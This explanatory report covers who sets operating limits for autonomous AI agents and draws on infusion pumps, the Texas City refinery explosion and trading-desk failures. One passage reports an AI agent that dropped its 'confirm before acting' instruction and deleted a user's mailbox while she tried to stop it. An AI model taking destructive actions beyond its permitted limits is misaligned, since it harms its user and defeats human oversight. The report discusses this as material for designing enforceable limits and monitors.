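# Who sets the acceptable operating envelope for autonomous AI agents

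## What an operating envelope is and who can set one

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take a series of actions without a person directing each one. The tools may include a web browser, a payment card, a company database or a computer's command line. A person states a goal, such as rebooking a trip, and a language model (the kind of AI that produces text) picks the steps. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that no agreed definition exists. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, uses four criteria: the system keeps information between interactions, plans in several steps, calls outside tools, and acts without approval of each step. A plain chatbot has no tools and no lasting memory. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) emphasizes that the model decides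 during the run which actions to take, in what order and how many. This matters more for setting limits because two runs of the same task may differ, so people can't approve the whole sequence of actions beforehand but can limit which actions the agent may take.

The operating envelope is the set of limits within which an agent or machine may act without further permission. In *AI-GRACE*, a method for planning agent deployments (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), the envelope includes the permitted and prohibited actions, the accounts, data and tools the agent can reach, the parties it may deal with, how long its mandate lasts, and the conditions for calling in a person or revoking permission. Most of these limits fall under six dimensions. The examples below imagine an agent that runs the office of a small dental practice.

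| Dimension | What it bounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Spending per purchase or per period | Up to $50 on one order of supplies |
| Permission scope | The systems, data and actions that the agent's credentials allow | It can read the appointment calendar but not patient records |
| Rate | Actions, requests or units of use in a given time; the maximum is a rate cap | At most 30 searches of a supplier's website an hour |
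| Duration | How long the permission lasts | Access to the mailbox ends on Friday, when the receptionist returns |
| Reversibility | Whether someone can undo the action | It may move a staff meeting but must ask before it emails a patient |
| Counterparties | Whom the agent may deal with | It may buy from two approved suppliers |

Reversibility usually determines which actions need a person's approval, and is seldom expressed as a number. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer servers, lets an agent read anything without approval, requires approval before it changes a live system, and forbids it to delete anything there. On a developer's test system, the same agent may make changes freely and delete with approval. Dayos, a software company that IMDA describes, sorted its internal IT tickets in a similar way. Its agent closes about 60% (password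 resets, for instance) without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

What an agent can access is separate from how freely it acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised with one that has many tools but keeps checking with its user. Course slides from UT Austin reduce any permission system to the questions of what the agent can touch and when it must ask.

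### Limits, set-points and enforcement

A set-point is the value a system should hold, and a limit is a boundary it must not cross. A thermostat holds a room at 20°C, while a separate cut-out shuts off the boiler if the water gets dangerously hot. In the dental practice, "keep 40 boxes of gloves in stock" is a set-point and "$50 an order" is a limit. An agent that misreads the set-point can still buy 400 boxes in orders of $50 or less.

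The system enforces a hard limit, and the person or agent doing the work cannot override it. A soft limit triggers a warning or prompt that the person can override on the spot. Hospitals have used both for years in infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a vein and compare each programmed dose with limits in a drug library. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), who work for the pump maker Baxter, analysed 13.7 million infusions recorded at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020 in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*. Clinicians overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. Hard limits accounted for fewer than one in ten alerts but 68% of the cases in which someone reprogrammed the pump. Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, because staff who reach a hard limit cannot continue with the same settings within the safety software. The data also don't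 show which overrides were mistakes, and doctors often raise a dose on purpose.

*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) followed one newborn intensive care unit for three years. Hard maximum limits stopped 160 attempts to exceed them, the largest at 29 times the maximum dose. The researchers checked 20 of these by hand and found that 15 were real discrepancies, while the other five may have been nurses running the pump fast to fill its tubing. Staff overrode 79% of soft maximum alerts, but these alerts also caught errors, leading staff to cancel or reprogram 2,093 infusions.

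With agents the corresponding problem is approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many mostly harmless actions.

When an agent takes orders in ordinary language, people can state a limit in its instructions or build it into the software around the model. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent (an open-source assistant that ran on her own computer) to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) reported that this worked for weeks in a test inbox, but that in her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and deleted her mail. Her post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, describes how she failed to stop the agent from her phone and ran to the computer. Nobody had overridden the limit, but it existed only as text that the model had to keep in its context. That makes it weaker than a soft limit, which at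 least stops the agent until a human answers.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code: instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the surrounding program enforces the permission rules. IMDA accordingly advises organisations to block a tool outright where they can, instead of telling the agent not to use it. Some limits, however, can't be fully enforced. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a scheme for agent budgets, classes limits on steps, outside calls and elapsed time as fully enforceable, because software can check them before each action. Limits on tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure model use, are harder to enforce because the total is known only when a call to the model ends, so one long call can exceed the budget before anything stops it.

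### A formal definition

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions for which all authorising conditions hold. Without the subscripts for time, it reads:

D = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

Here A is everything the agent could do, a is one action, and ∧ means "and". To be in D, an action must fit the task the person meant (σ), rest on admissible information (ε), follow a permitted method (π), and fall within what the institution has authorised (ι). If an action fails any of these conditions, the agent must refer the matter to someone or leave it alone. If an action is at the boundary of D, the agent must ask.

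Their example is an agent that rebooks a business trip. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same, the fare rises by no more than $200 and the airline data is less than 15 minutes old. A flight that costs $150 more is within the price limit, but if the agent found it in hour-old data, the action fails the data requirement (ε) and is outside the envelope. Even inside the envelope, the agent may only hold the fare and draft a notice, and it needs approval to buy the ticket.

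Often nobody can be certain that the conditions hold, because a model has inferred them from loosely worded requests and documents. The second version of the definition replaces certainty with a threshold:

D_α = { a ∈ A : Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a)) }

R(a) measures how severe the action is, and α is the confidence required to take it. A more severe action never requires less confidence. Suppose α is 0.90 for holding a fare and 0.99 for buying a ticket. An agent with well-founded 95% confidence that all four conditions hold may hold the fare but not buy the ticket.

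The definition is useful because it shows that somebody has to choose the conditions, the severity scale and the threshold, but it gives no guidance on who that should be. Armesto and Kolb report no experiment, and they state that "authorised" means authorised under some policy, which may be a bad one. The probability is also a weak point, since an overconfident model will widen its envelope.

### How limits combine

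Actions that are each permitted can add up to something nobody would have permitted. Armesto and Kolb deal with this by adding a condition on the whole sequence, which covers the order of steps, separation of duties and accumulated risk. A purchasing agent shows why the addition matters. Suppose it may spend $50 per purchase, makes 10 purchases a minute, and develops a fault that a person notices after 30 minutes. Then:

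possible loss = limit per purchase × purchases per minute × minutes until someone notices

$50 × 10 × 30 = $15,000

The agent made 300 purchases in 30 minutes, each within its per-purchase limit. A budget of $500 a day would have run out at the tenth purchase, after one minute, and blocked the rest. *RATION* (2026), a system that derives an agent's permissions from the user's request, sets separate limits on each action and on the total across calls.

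Other changes help less than the daily budget. The possible loss is $7,500 if the person notices within 15 minutes, or $1,500 with a rate cap of one purchase a minute. Both amounts depend on when somebody checks, while the maximum daily loss under the budget does not. However, the budget also blocks the eleventh legitimate $50 order on a busy day.

A budget also limits only the spending it covers. If each agent has a budget of $500 a day, a fault that runs past midnight can use a second day's $500, and four agents can together lose $2,000 in a day. Cuneo and colleagues therefore want the decision to deploy to cover aggregate exposure, including simultaneous actions and their sequence, rather than a list of separate limits.

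### Three forms of drift

Set-point drift occurs when accepted practice, or the limit itself, gradually moves away from what was decided, even though no one has made a new decision. The term covers boundaries as well as set-points.

In one form, people raise the limit in small steps. The $50 cap blocks an order, so a manager raises the cap by 15%. Five such increases bring it to just over $100. Each increase had a reason, but nobody decided to double the cap or recalculated the total above, which is now about $30,000.

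In another, the numerical limit stays the same but practice departs from it. In the newborn unit that Melton and colleagues studied, the share of all pump alerts that staff overrode rose from 71.4% in 2014 to 76.4% in 2016. The change is small, and the hospital was revising its drug library four or five times a year, so staff habits may not be the whole cause. Nurses also ran between 11% and 16% of infusions in a basic mode that skips the dose limits, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they were using. For agents, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or amend a proposed action and how fast they answer. Few rejections and quick answers may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but they may equally mean that the agent proposes sensible actions. The figures can be a reason to investigate, but other evidence is needed to tell which explanation is right.

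The last form is the hardest to see because the number stays the same while a change in how it is measured lets it permit more. For example, a software update might apply a $500 daily budget to each agent instead of to the whole account, and the settings page would still show $500. Armesto and Kolb make the related formal point that if the list of possible actions stays fixed, stricter conditions can only shrink an envelope, but adding a tool or splitting one action into several creates a different envelope.

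The evidence behind a number can also stop applying even though it is still valid, a distinction Shajari (2026) draws in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. A test of version 17 of an agent is still valid after version 18 replaces it, but it may no longer justify what the agent is allowed to do. Shajari proposes software that re-derives the agent's authority when such a change occurs, and has tried it in simulated trading. Cuneo and colleagues propose an organisational rule that staff may narrow an envelope as a protective response, but any expansion needs a new decision.

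### Who can set a limit

The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent product. Much of its influence comes from default settings, which apply unless someone changes them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products and research, reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex starts with network access off. IMDA warns that OpenClaw's default settings are permissive.

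The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work, and the user is the individual who gives it tasks. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company in IMDA's collection of cases, the human resources director declares a maximum bank transfer before each monthly payroll run, equal to base salary plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. Users may also set limits, such as a purchase price above which the agent must ask. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Responsibility for the pumps was divided in the same way. A manufacturer supplied the software, a hospital team of doctors, pharmacists and nurse practitioners wrote the limits, and the bedside nurse decided whether to override a warning.

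Three other parties, outside that chain, can also limit the agent. An infrastructure provider runs the computers, payment rails or login systems the agent depends on, and can cap or cut off the agent's use of them. A counterparty, such as a shop or a website, can refuse to deal with it. A regulator can forbid an action or attach conditions to it. In Shajari's model, one party declares a ceiling, and the policies of the organisation, the resource owner and the regulator can narrow it. When several enforced limits cover the same thing, the tightest applies. If a user allows $200, the employer $100 and the card issuer $50, the card issuer has set the limit.

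The seventh "party" is an automatic check, a program that allows or blocks each action an agent attempts and is sometimes itself a language model. IMDA considers model-based checks most useful where fixed rules work poorly, as with harmful content, which takes many forms. A check's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. If an agent attempts 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the check allows two of the dangerous ones and blocks 20 of the 990 harmless ones, the miss rate is 20% and the false alarm rate is about 2%. A stricter setting usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate, and some person or company has chosen the balance.

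Five questions help explain how a particular limit came about. They apply to the Texas City refinery, trading desks and cloud computing, and equally to seven cases involving AI agents: Claude Code's approvals, an Amazon agent with an engineer's permissions, spending limits for agents that buy things, Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent, AI prescribing in Utah, the limits AI labs put on agents under test, and the labs' thresholds for releasing models.

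1. Who chose the limit? Sometimes nobody did, and a default stood.
2. On what evidence? It may be a test, a record of past losses, or a round number that seemed safe.
3. Who may change it for good?
4. Who can override it in the moment, for a single action?
5. Who bears the loss when it is wrong? A loose limit costs whoever suffers the damage, and a tight one costs whoever needed the work done.

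## Safe operating limits at the Texas City refinery

Refineries and chemical plants have worked with written operating limits for decades. A distillation tower, which separates liquids by boiling them, has to stay within limits on temperature, pressure, flow and liquid level, and going outside them can kill people. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has regulated these limits since 1992 under 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR). The rule requires employers to document safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and chemical composition, and to evaluate the consequences of going outside them. It doesn't specify the numbers, and its list of variables, which is only a set of examples, omits liquid level, the variable that mattered most at Texas City.

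### How a plant sets its limits

Most plants use several ranges, one inside another. *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, by the consultants Jim Klein and Jim Thompson in Chemical Processing, gives the example of a process that normally runs between 100 and 120°C. Suppose its safe upper limit is 150°C. Between 120 and 150°C, operators or the control system try to bring the temperature back down, perhaps after an alarm at 130°C. The alarm is a soft limit, while an interlock, a device that automatically cuts off the heat at 140°C, would be a hard one. Above 150°C the plant is in an emergency. Some equipment has a buffer beyond the safe limit before the worst can happen, but often there is none, so operators should shut down early if in doubt.

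The evidence for these numbers comes from equipment design data, which show what pressure or temperature a vessel can withstand, and from a process hazard analysis, which shows which variables need a limit. For the analysis, the employer assembles a team that includes at least one person who knows the particular process. In the most common method, the hazard and operability study, the team goes through the plant part by part and asks what would happen with, for instance, more flow, less flow or no flow, and whether the existing safeguards would be enough. The team must also consider earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, and the employer must repeat the analysis at least every five years.

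Management of change is the formal review required before anyone alters equipment, chemicals, technology or a procedure. The employer has to record the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it, and then train the affected staff. Only like-for-like replacements are exempt. Cuneo and colleagues similarly propose that any expansion of an agent's envelope should need a new decision, but the refinery rule also covers changes that tighten a limit.

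### The startup of 23 March 2005

BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was the third-largest in the country. On 23 March 2005 its operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), reconstructs the day from control-system data, interviews and instrument tests.

The written procedure required operators to fill the bottom of the tower until the level gauge read 50%, or about 6.5 feet of liquid. An automatic valve would then hold the level at this set-point by draining liquid to storage. The gauge covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet, so it could not show how far above nine feet the liquid had risen.

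The night crew filled the tower to a reading of 99%, which was common practice. The real level was 13 feet. One high-level alarm came on at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on, but a second failed to sound. After the morning shift change, the crew resumed pumping liquid in. The control-room operator believed he had been told not to send the heavier product to storage and kept the drain valve shut. For about three hours, liquid went in and almost none came out. Meanwhile the gauge, which staff had calibrated using the wrong liquid density, showed a falling level.

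| Time | Gauge reading | Level according to the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the readings looked normal to him. A short calculation would have suggested otherwise. The control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and, because of another faulty reading, 4,100 leaving. Even with that error:

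(20,000 − 4,100) ÷ 24 × 3 ≈ 2,000 barrels gained in three hours

The startup procedure did not require this calculation or include instructions for it, and the control system displayed the two flows on separate screens.

At 12:42 p.m. the operator began to open the drain valve, but it was too late. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The tower's contents expanded and spilled over the top at 1:14 p.m. Rising pressure opened three relief valves, which released about 51,900 gallons into a disposal system designed in the 1950s, whose stack was open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited at 1:20 p.m.

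The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the disposal drum. None of the contractors in the area was needed for the startup. BP and others lost more than $1.5 billion, and OSHA fined BP $21 million, but the contractors who died had no part in choosing or overriding the tower's limits.

### Nineteen startups

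CSB investigators reviewed computer records of 19 startups between April 2000 and March 2005, ending with the fatal one. The liquid rose above the gauge's range in 15 of them and stayed there for more than an hour in eight. Pressure exceeded its alarm setting in 14. The level stayed within the gauge's range and the pressure within its alarm limits in only one startup. BP did not treat any of the 18 earlier startups as abnormal, and its engineers and supervisors told investigators they were unaware of these deviations, although they had access to the data.

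The operators filled the tower so high because the level tended to swing during startup. If it fell too far, liquid would stop flowing to a furnace, which could damage the furnace and halt the startup. Over the 19 startups, the high-level alarm was on for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for about five. BP's training had not covered the danger of overfilling the tower.

The procedure limited heating of the tower to 50°F an hour. In the last startup the crew heated it at 73°F an hour, which was over the limit but slower than in most earlier startups, when the rate had exceeded 100°F an hour. A crew that judged by experience would have seen little cause for alarm.

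BP's policy required a management of change review before staff revised a startup procedure or intentionally ran a system outside its safe limits. In practice, managers let operators and supervisors write "N/A" beside any step and do it another way without a review. The same managers certified every year that the procedures were accurate. This was the form of drift in which practice changes but the written figure, here 50%, does not.

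After the explosion, BP emphasised that following the procedure would have prevented it. This is plausible, since a valve set to hold the level at 50% would have drained a tower reading 97%. But the procedure included no instructions for handling swings in the level, and operators believed that a 50% level put the furnace at risk. The CSB criticised managers for neither fixing that problem nor enforcing the procedure, and so teaching staff to treat it as guidance.

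### The missing limit

BP had set a target level and two alarms for the tower, but no safe upper limit on the level. The only safe operating limit it had documented for the tower was the maximum pressure, which was still listed as 70 pounds per square inch although BP had lowered it to 40 in 2003. The document also didn't include the consequences of a high level or the steps for recovering from one.

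A hazard analysis should have found the gap. Teams analysed the unit in 1993, 1998 and 2003, but none identified that an overfilled tower could send liquid into the disposal drum. In February 1994 another tower in the same unit had overfilled and released a large amount of vapour from the same stack, but the 1998 team did not address that incident.

BP also had a computer program for its operating envelopes, which was supposed to record how often and for how long each unit ran outside its limits. Crossing a "not to exceed" limit was meant to trigger an incident report, or a management of change review if it kept happening. Refinery managers cited the program to BP's senior management as an important control on risk, but nobody had activated the feature that reported deviations to operations managers. Even if activated, the feature would not have revealed the overfilling, because the program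 had no upper limit for the tower's level.

Each area's superintendent had formal authority to approve a change, but on an ordinary shift the crew could depart from the procedure by themselves. They could also carry on with an alarm sounding, as they did throughout the final startup. The tower had no interlock to stop the feed if the level rose too high. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had recommended this kind of automatic protection after a 1994 accident at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, where operators had also pumped liquid into a tower for hours with the outlet shut.

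### Two accounts of drift

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this kind of movement eight years before the explosion, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving within a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the business fails economically, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push staff away from the first boundary by asking for efficiency, and staff move away from the second by looking for easier ways to work. Both pressures lead toward the third boundary, and people move closer to it as they try small changes from day to day and keep those that save money or effort.

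BP cut the Texas City refinery's fixed costs by nearly 25% in 1999, and between 1998 and 2004 the training department shrank from 28 people to eight. In 2001 a management of change review called for two control-room operators during startups. During the startup that led to the March 2005 explosion, one operator was running three process units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

Rasmussen also explains why nobody notices how close the boundary is. A hazardous plant has several layers of protection, so when one fails, usually nothing happens. At Texas City, the glass for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for years. The second alarm was broken, and engineers' 2002 proposal to connect the disposal system to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, had been rejected in favour of a cheaper option. Different people were responsible for these decisions and for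 where the trailers were placed. The danger of overfilling the tower depended on all of these factors, and the operator filling it could not see them all.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers examined the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made further damage easier to accept. Her account fits the operators' belief that a 97% reading was normal, and the lack of any investigation after 18 startups. But NASA accepted the damage through formal reviews in which engineers argued over data, whereas the new practice at Texas City took hold without any review. A management of change process might have caught the problem, but a review can also formally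 approve a departure from the limits, as happened at NASA.

Critics object that accounts like these are much better at explaining an accident than at predicting one. Many plants operate under cost pressure and depart from their procedures, and most of them don't explode. Some departures are improvements, and they look the same as the dangerous ones until something goes wrong. Someone who had read the Texas City records in 2004 could have said that the startups were out of control, but not which one would end in disaster. Neither account gives a rate of drift or a distance to the boundary. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. This shows that the mechanism is coherent, but because the simulation is built on Rasmussen's assumptions, it can't show how often real organisations behave that way.

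The objection is fair, but the records are still useful. A manager didn't need to predict an explosion to see that 15 of 19 startups had exceeded the gauge's range. Rasmussen himself recommends identifying the boundaries of safe operation, making them visible to the people at work and letting them practise near them. He is sceptical of just widening the safety margin, because people under pressure tend to use it up.

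### Limits with a required response

After the explosion, the American Petroleum Institute (API) issued new or revised guidance on trailers, pressure relief, safety indicators and worker fatigue, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in March 2025. By then, recipients had satisfied 25 of the board's 26 recommendations. The remaining recommendation is for OSHA to require management of change reviews for budget cuts, staffing changes and reorganisations. As of August 2026, OSHA's rule in the eCFR still did not mention these changes.

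API's *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021) deals more directly with what should happen when a plant crosses a limit. It is the second edition of RP 584, a recommended practice first published in 2014. It was not a response to Texas City, and refineries had used similar schemes since at least the 1990s. An integrity operating window sets limits on a variable, and equipment can be damaged if the process stays outside them for a given time. The practice sorts these limits into three classes by how quickly someone has to act.

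| Class of limit | What can happen beyond it | Response and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Equipment deteriorates rapidly | Operators act immediately, often prompted by an alarm |
| Standard | Damage builds up if the condition lasts | Staff usually have time to plan a correction |
| Informational | The condition may contribute to later problems | Specialists follow the trend over the long term |

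Jerold Danis, a metallurgical engineer, describes how to run such a programme in *Prevent Corrosion and Ensure Reliability* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2020). For example, if the liquid at the top of a crude-oil tower turns acidic, the operator may check the pump that injects a neutralising chemical, add more of the chemical or increase the wash water. The operator then records what was done. The people responsible receive an automatic notice when a reading crosses a critical or standard limit, and they review all the data at least once a quarter. They may take fewer samples after perhaps two years, but only after a joint decision that goes through management of change.

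BP's envelope program lacked these notices and reviews. They still depend on somebody having listed the right variable, and because RP 584 deals mainly with corrosion, a plant could follow it and have no limit to prevent a tower from being overfilled. The general safety rule is supposed to cover that case, but Klein and Thompson report from their audits that some plants still have only one set of limits and don't indicate whether they are normal operating limits or safe ones.

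## Risk limits on trading desks

A trading desk is a team at a bank or brokerage that buys and sells one kind of asset, such as European shares or corporate debt. Like a refinery, it has several layers of limits, some that trigger warnings and some that block actions. A refinery operator can in principle check a tower's level with a second gauge, but a portfolio's risk can only be estimated, so whoever chooses how to estimate it influences how much the desk may trade.

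### Who sets the limits

In a large bank, the board approves the total risk the bank is willing to take. A risk department, whose staff should not report to the traders, divides that total into limits for each desk, and the head of a desk may set tighter limits for individual traders. Regulators mostly require firms to have limits but let them choose the numbers. Exchanges also set limits, such as a maximum order size.

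The examples below imagine a small desk that trades shares.

| Kind of limit | What it bounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | How much the desk holds | At most $20 million of any one company's shares |
| Order size | How much it can buy or sell at once | At most $1 million an order |
| Loss | How much it can lose before it must stop | Trading ends for the day after a loss of $3 million |
| Value at risk | An estimate of how much it could lose | At most $2 million a day, at 95% confidence |

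The first three need little more than market prices, but value at risk (VaR) needs a model. VaR is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a given period:

VaR_α = min { x : Pr[L > x] ≤ 1 − α }

L is the loss over the period and α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, VaR is the smallest amount x for which the chance of losing more than x is at most 5%.

A desk can estimate its value at risk (VaR) by applying the price changes of past days to today's portfolio. Suppose it does this for the last 100 trading days, and the six largest losses are $9 million, $5 million, $4 million, $3 million, $2.5 million and $2 million. Losses exceed $2 million on five of the 100 days, so the 95% VaR is $2 million. If the largest loss were $90 million instead of $9 million, the VaR would still be $2 million, because it doesn't depend on how far losses exceed that threshold.

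A desk that doubles all its positions doubles its VaR to $4 million and breaks its limit. But if somebody then replaces the VaR model with one that halves every estimated price change, the doubled portfolio's VaR falls back to $2 million, and the desk is within the same limit again.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that lasted 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the causes.

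Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order, and they didn't retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and that reused its on-switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

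When the market opened on 1 August, the switch started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. It made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

The account that collected these unexplained trades had a position limit of $2 million. At the morning's average pace, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed it in about one second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Senior employees saw the position growing but couldn't tell where it came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which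 started Power Peg on those as well.

Knight had loss limits that automatically shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups. These guarded against a strategy losing money, but the fault on 1 August was in the router. Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls in 2011, but it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. Like the hazard analysis teams at Texas City, it did not identify the missing limit.

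SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The threshold must cover total exposure, so a separate cap on each order isn't enough. Other controls must catch likely errors, including duplicate orders and orders of an abnormal price or size. The rule requires the thresholds to be "appropriate" but gives no figures, so the broker decides what is appropriate.

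Under subsection (d) of the rule, the financial controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer that trades through the broker can't loosen its own limit. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. However, the rule does not say which department of the broker should choose the thresholds, or require the risk department to be separate from the traders.

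The certification did little at Knight. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, but the SEC ruled that this did not certify that the controls complied. He hadn't noticed the difference, and eight senior employees had signed similar wording. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule, and its trading loss was almost 40 times as large. Knight's orders that morning also gave some other investors worse prices and others better ones.

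### JPMorgan's London Whale, 2012

The limit at Knight failed to stop anything, and managers at JPMorgan Chase let a portfolio grow even though they knew it was over its limits. The portfolio belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. It consisted of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. One of the office's London traders took such large positions that competitors called him the London Whale.

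In March 2013, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the portfolio's net size had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, and that the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on it that year. The portfolio exceeded the limits on all five risk measures the office used, and the subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches between January and April.

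In January the portfolio pushed the entire bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved an increase to $140 million until the end of the month. The office expected to have a new VaR model by then. When the model came into use on 30 January, the office's measured VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the traders kept adding to their positions.

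There can be good reasons to replace a model, and the office argued that the old one overstated its risk. But the new one relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and these contained mistakes. In January 2013 the bank's own review described one of them. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rate that rises from 100 to 110:

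correct: 10 ÷ 105 = 9.5%

as calculated: 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so this error halved every movement it affected. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

Other risk measures besides VaR also gave warnings. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an investor website's summary of the Senate report, describes another risk model that put possible losses at $6.3 billion, close to what the bank eventually lost. A risk manager in the office called the figure "garbage". By February, the portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in the price of credit risk had reached about 270% of its limit. Ina Drew, who ran the office, considered the limit outdated and agreed to raise it, writing, "I have no memory of this limit." By 17 April the portfolio had been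 over that limit for 71 days and exceeded it by 1,074%.

Drew may have been right that the limit was out of date, but a limit no longer works if the head of the business has forgotten it and traders can exceed it for 71 days. The bank employed people to set and monitor limits, but the person responsible for the portfolio's results helped decide whether this limit still mattered, and the bank's shareholders bore the loss.

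### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a bank holiday in London, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the bank's British trading company, wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the software's field for the number of share index units instead of the field for the basket's value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

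Two regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises their safety and soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the order through the bank's systems minute by minute.

The trader looked at a field that should have shown the basket's total value. A data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price of a unit and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

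At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks. The rest were soft, and the trader could override them all with a single button. The clearest warning should have come from a soft limit of $100 million on the value of the entire basket. Because of the missing data, its message said only that the system could not find the total, and it was at the bottom of the list. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down. Another box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

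| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing stopped them before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Whole basket | 349 | $444 billion |

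The main hard block capped the order for each company's shares at $2 billion. The 291 orders that passed it averaged about $670 million. Each was within its limit but the total was far too large, as with the imaginary purchasing agent that makes 300 purchases of $50. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. Citigroup had not introduced this block in London, where it would have cancelled the whole basket.

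Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order at 9:10 a.m. This was a small part of the basket because the trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the day. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

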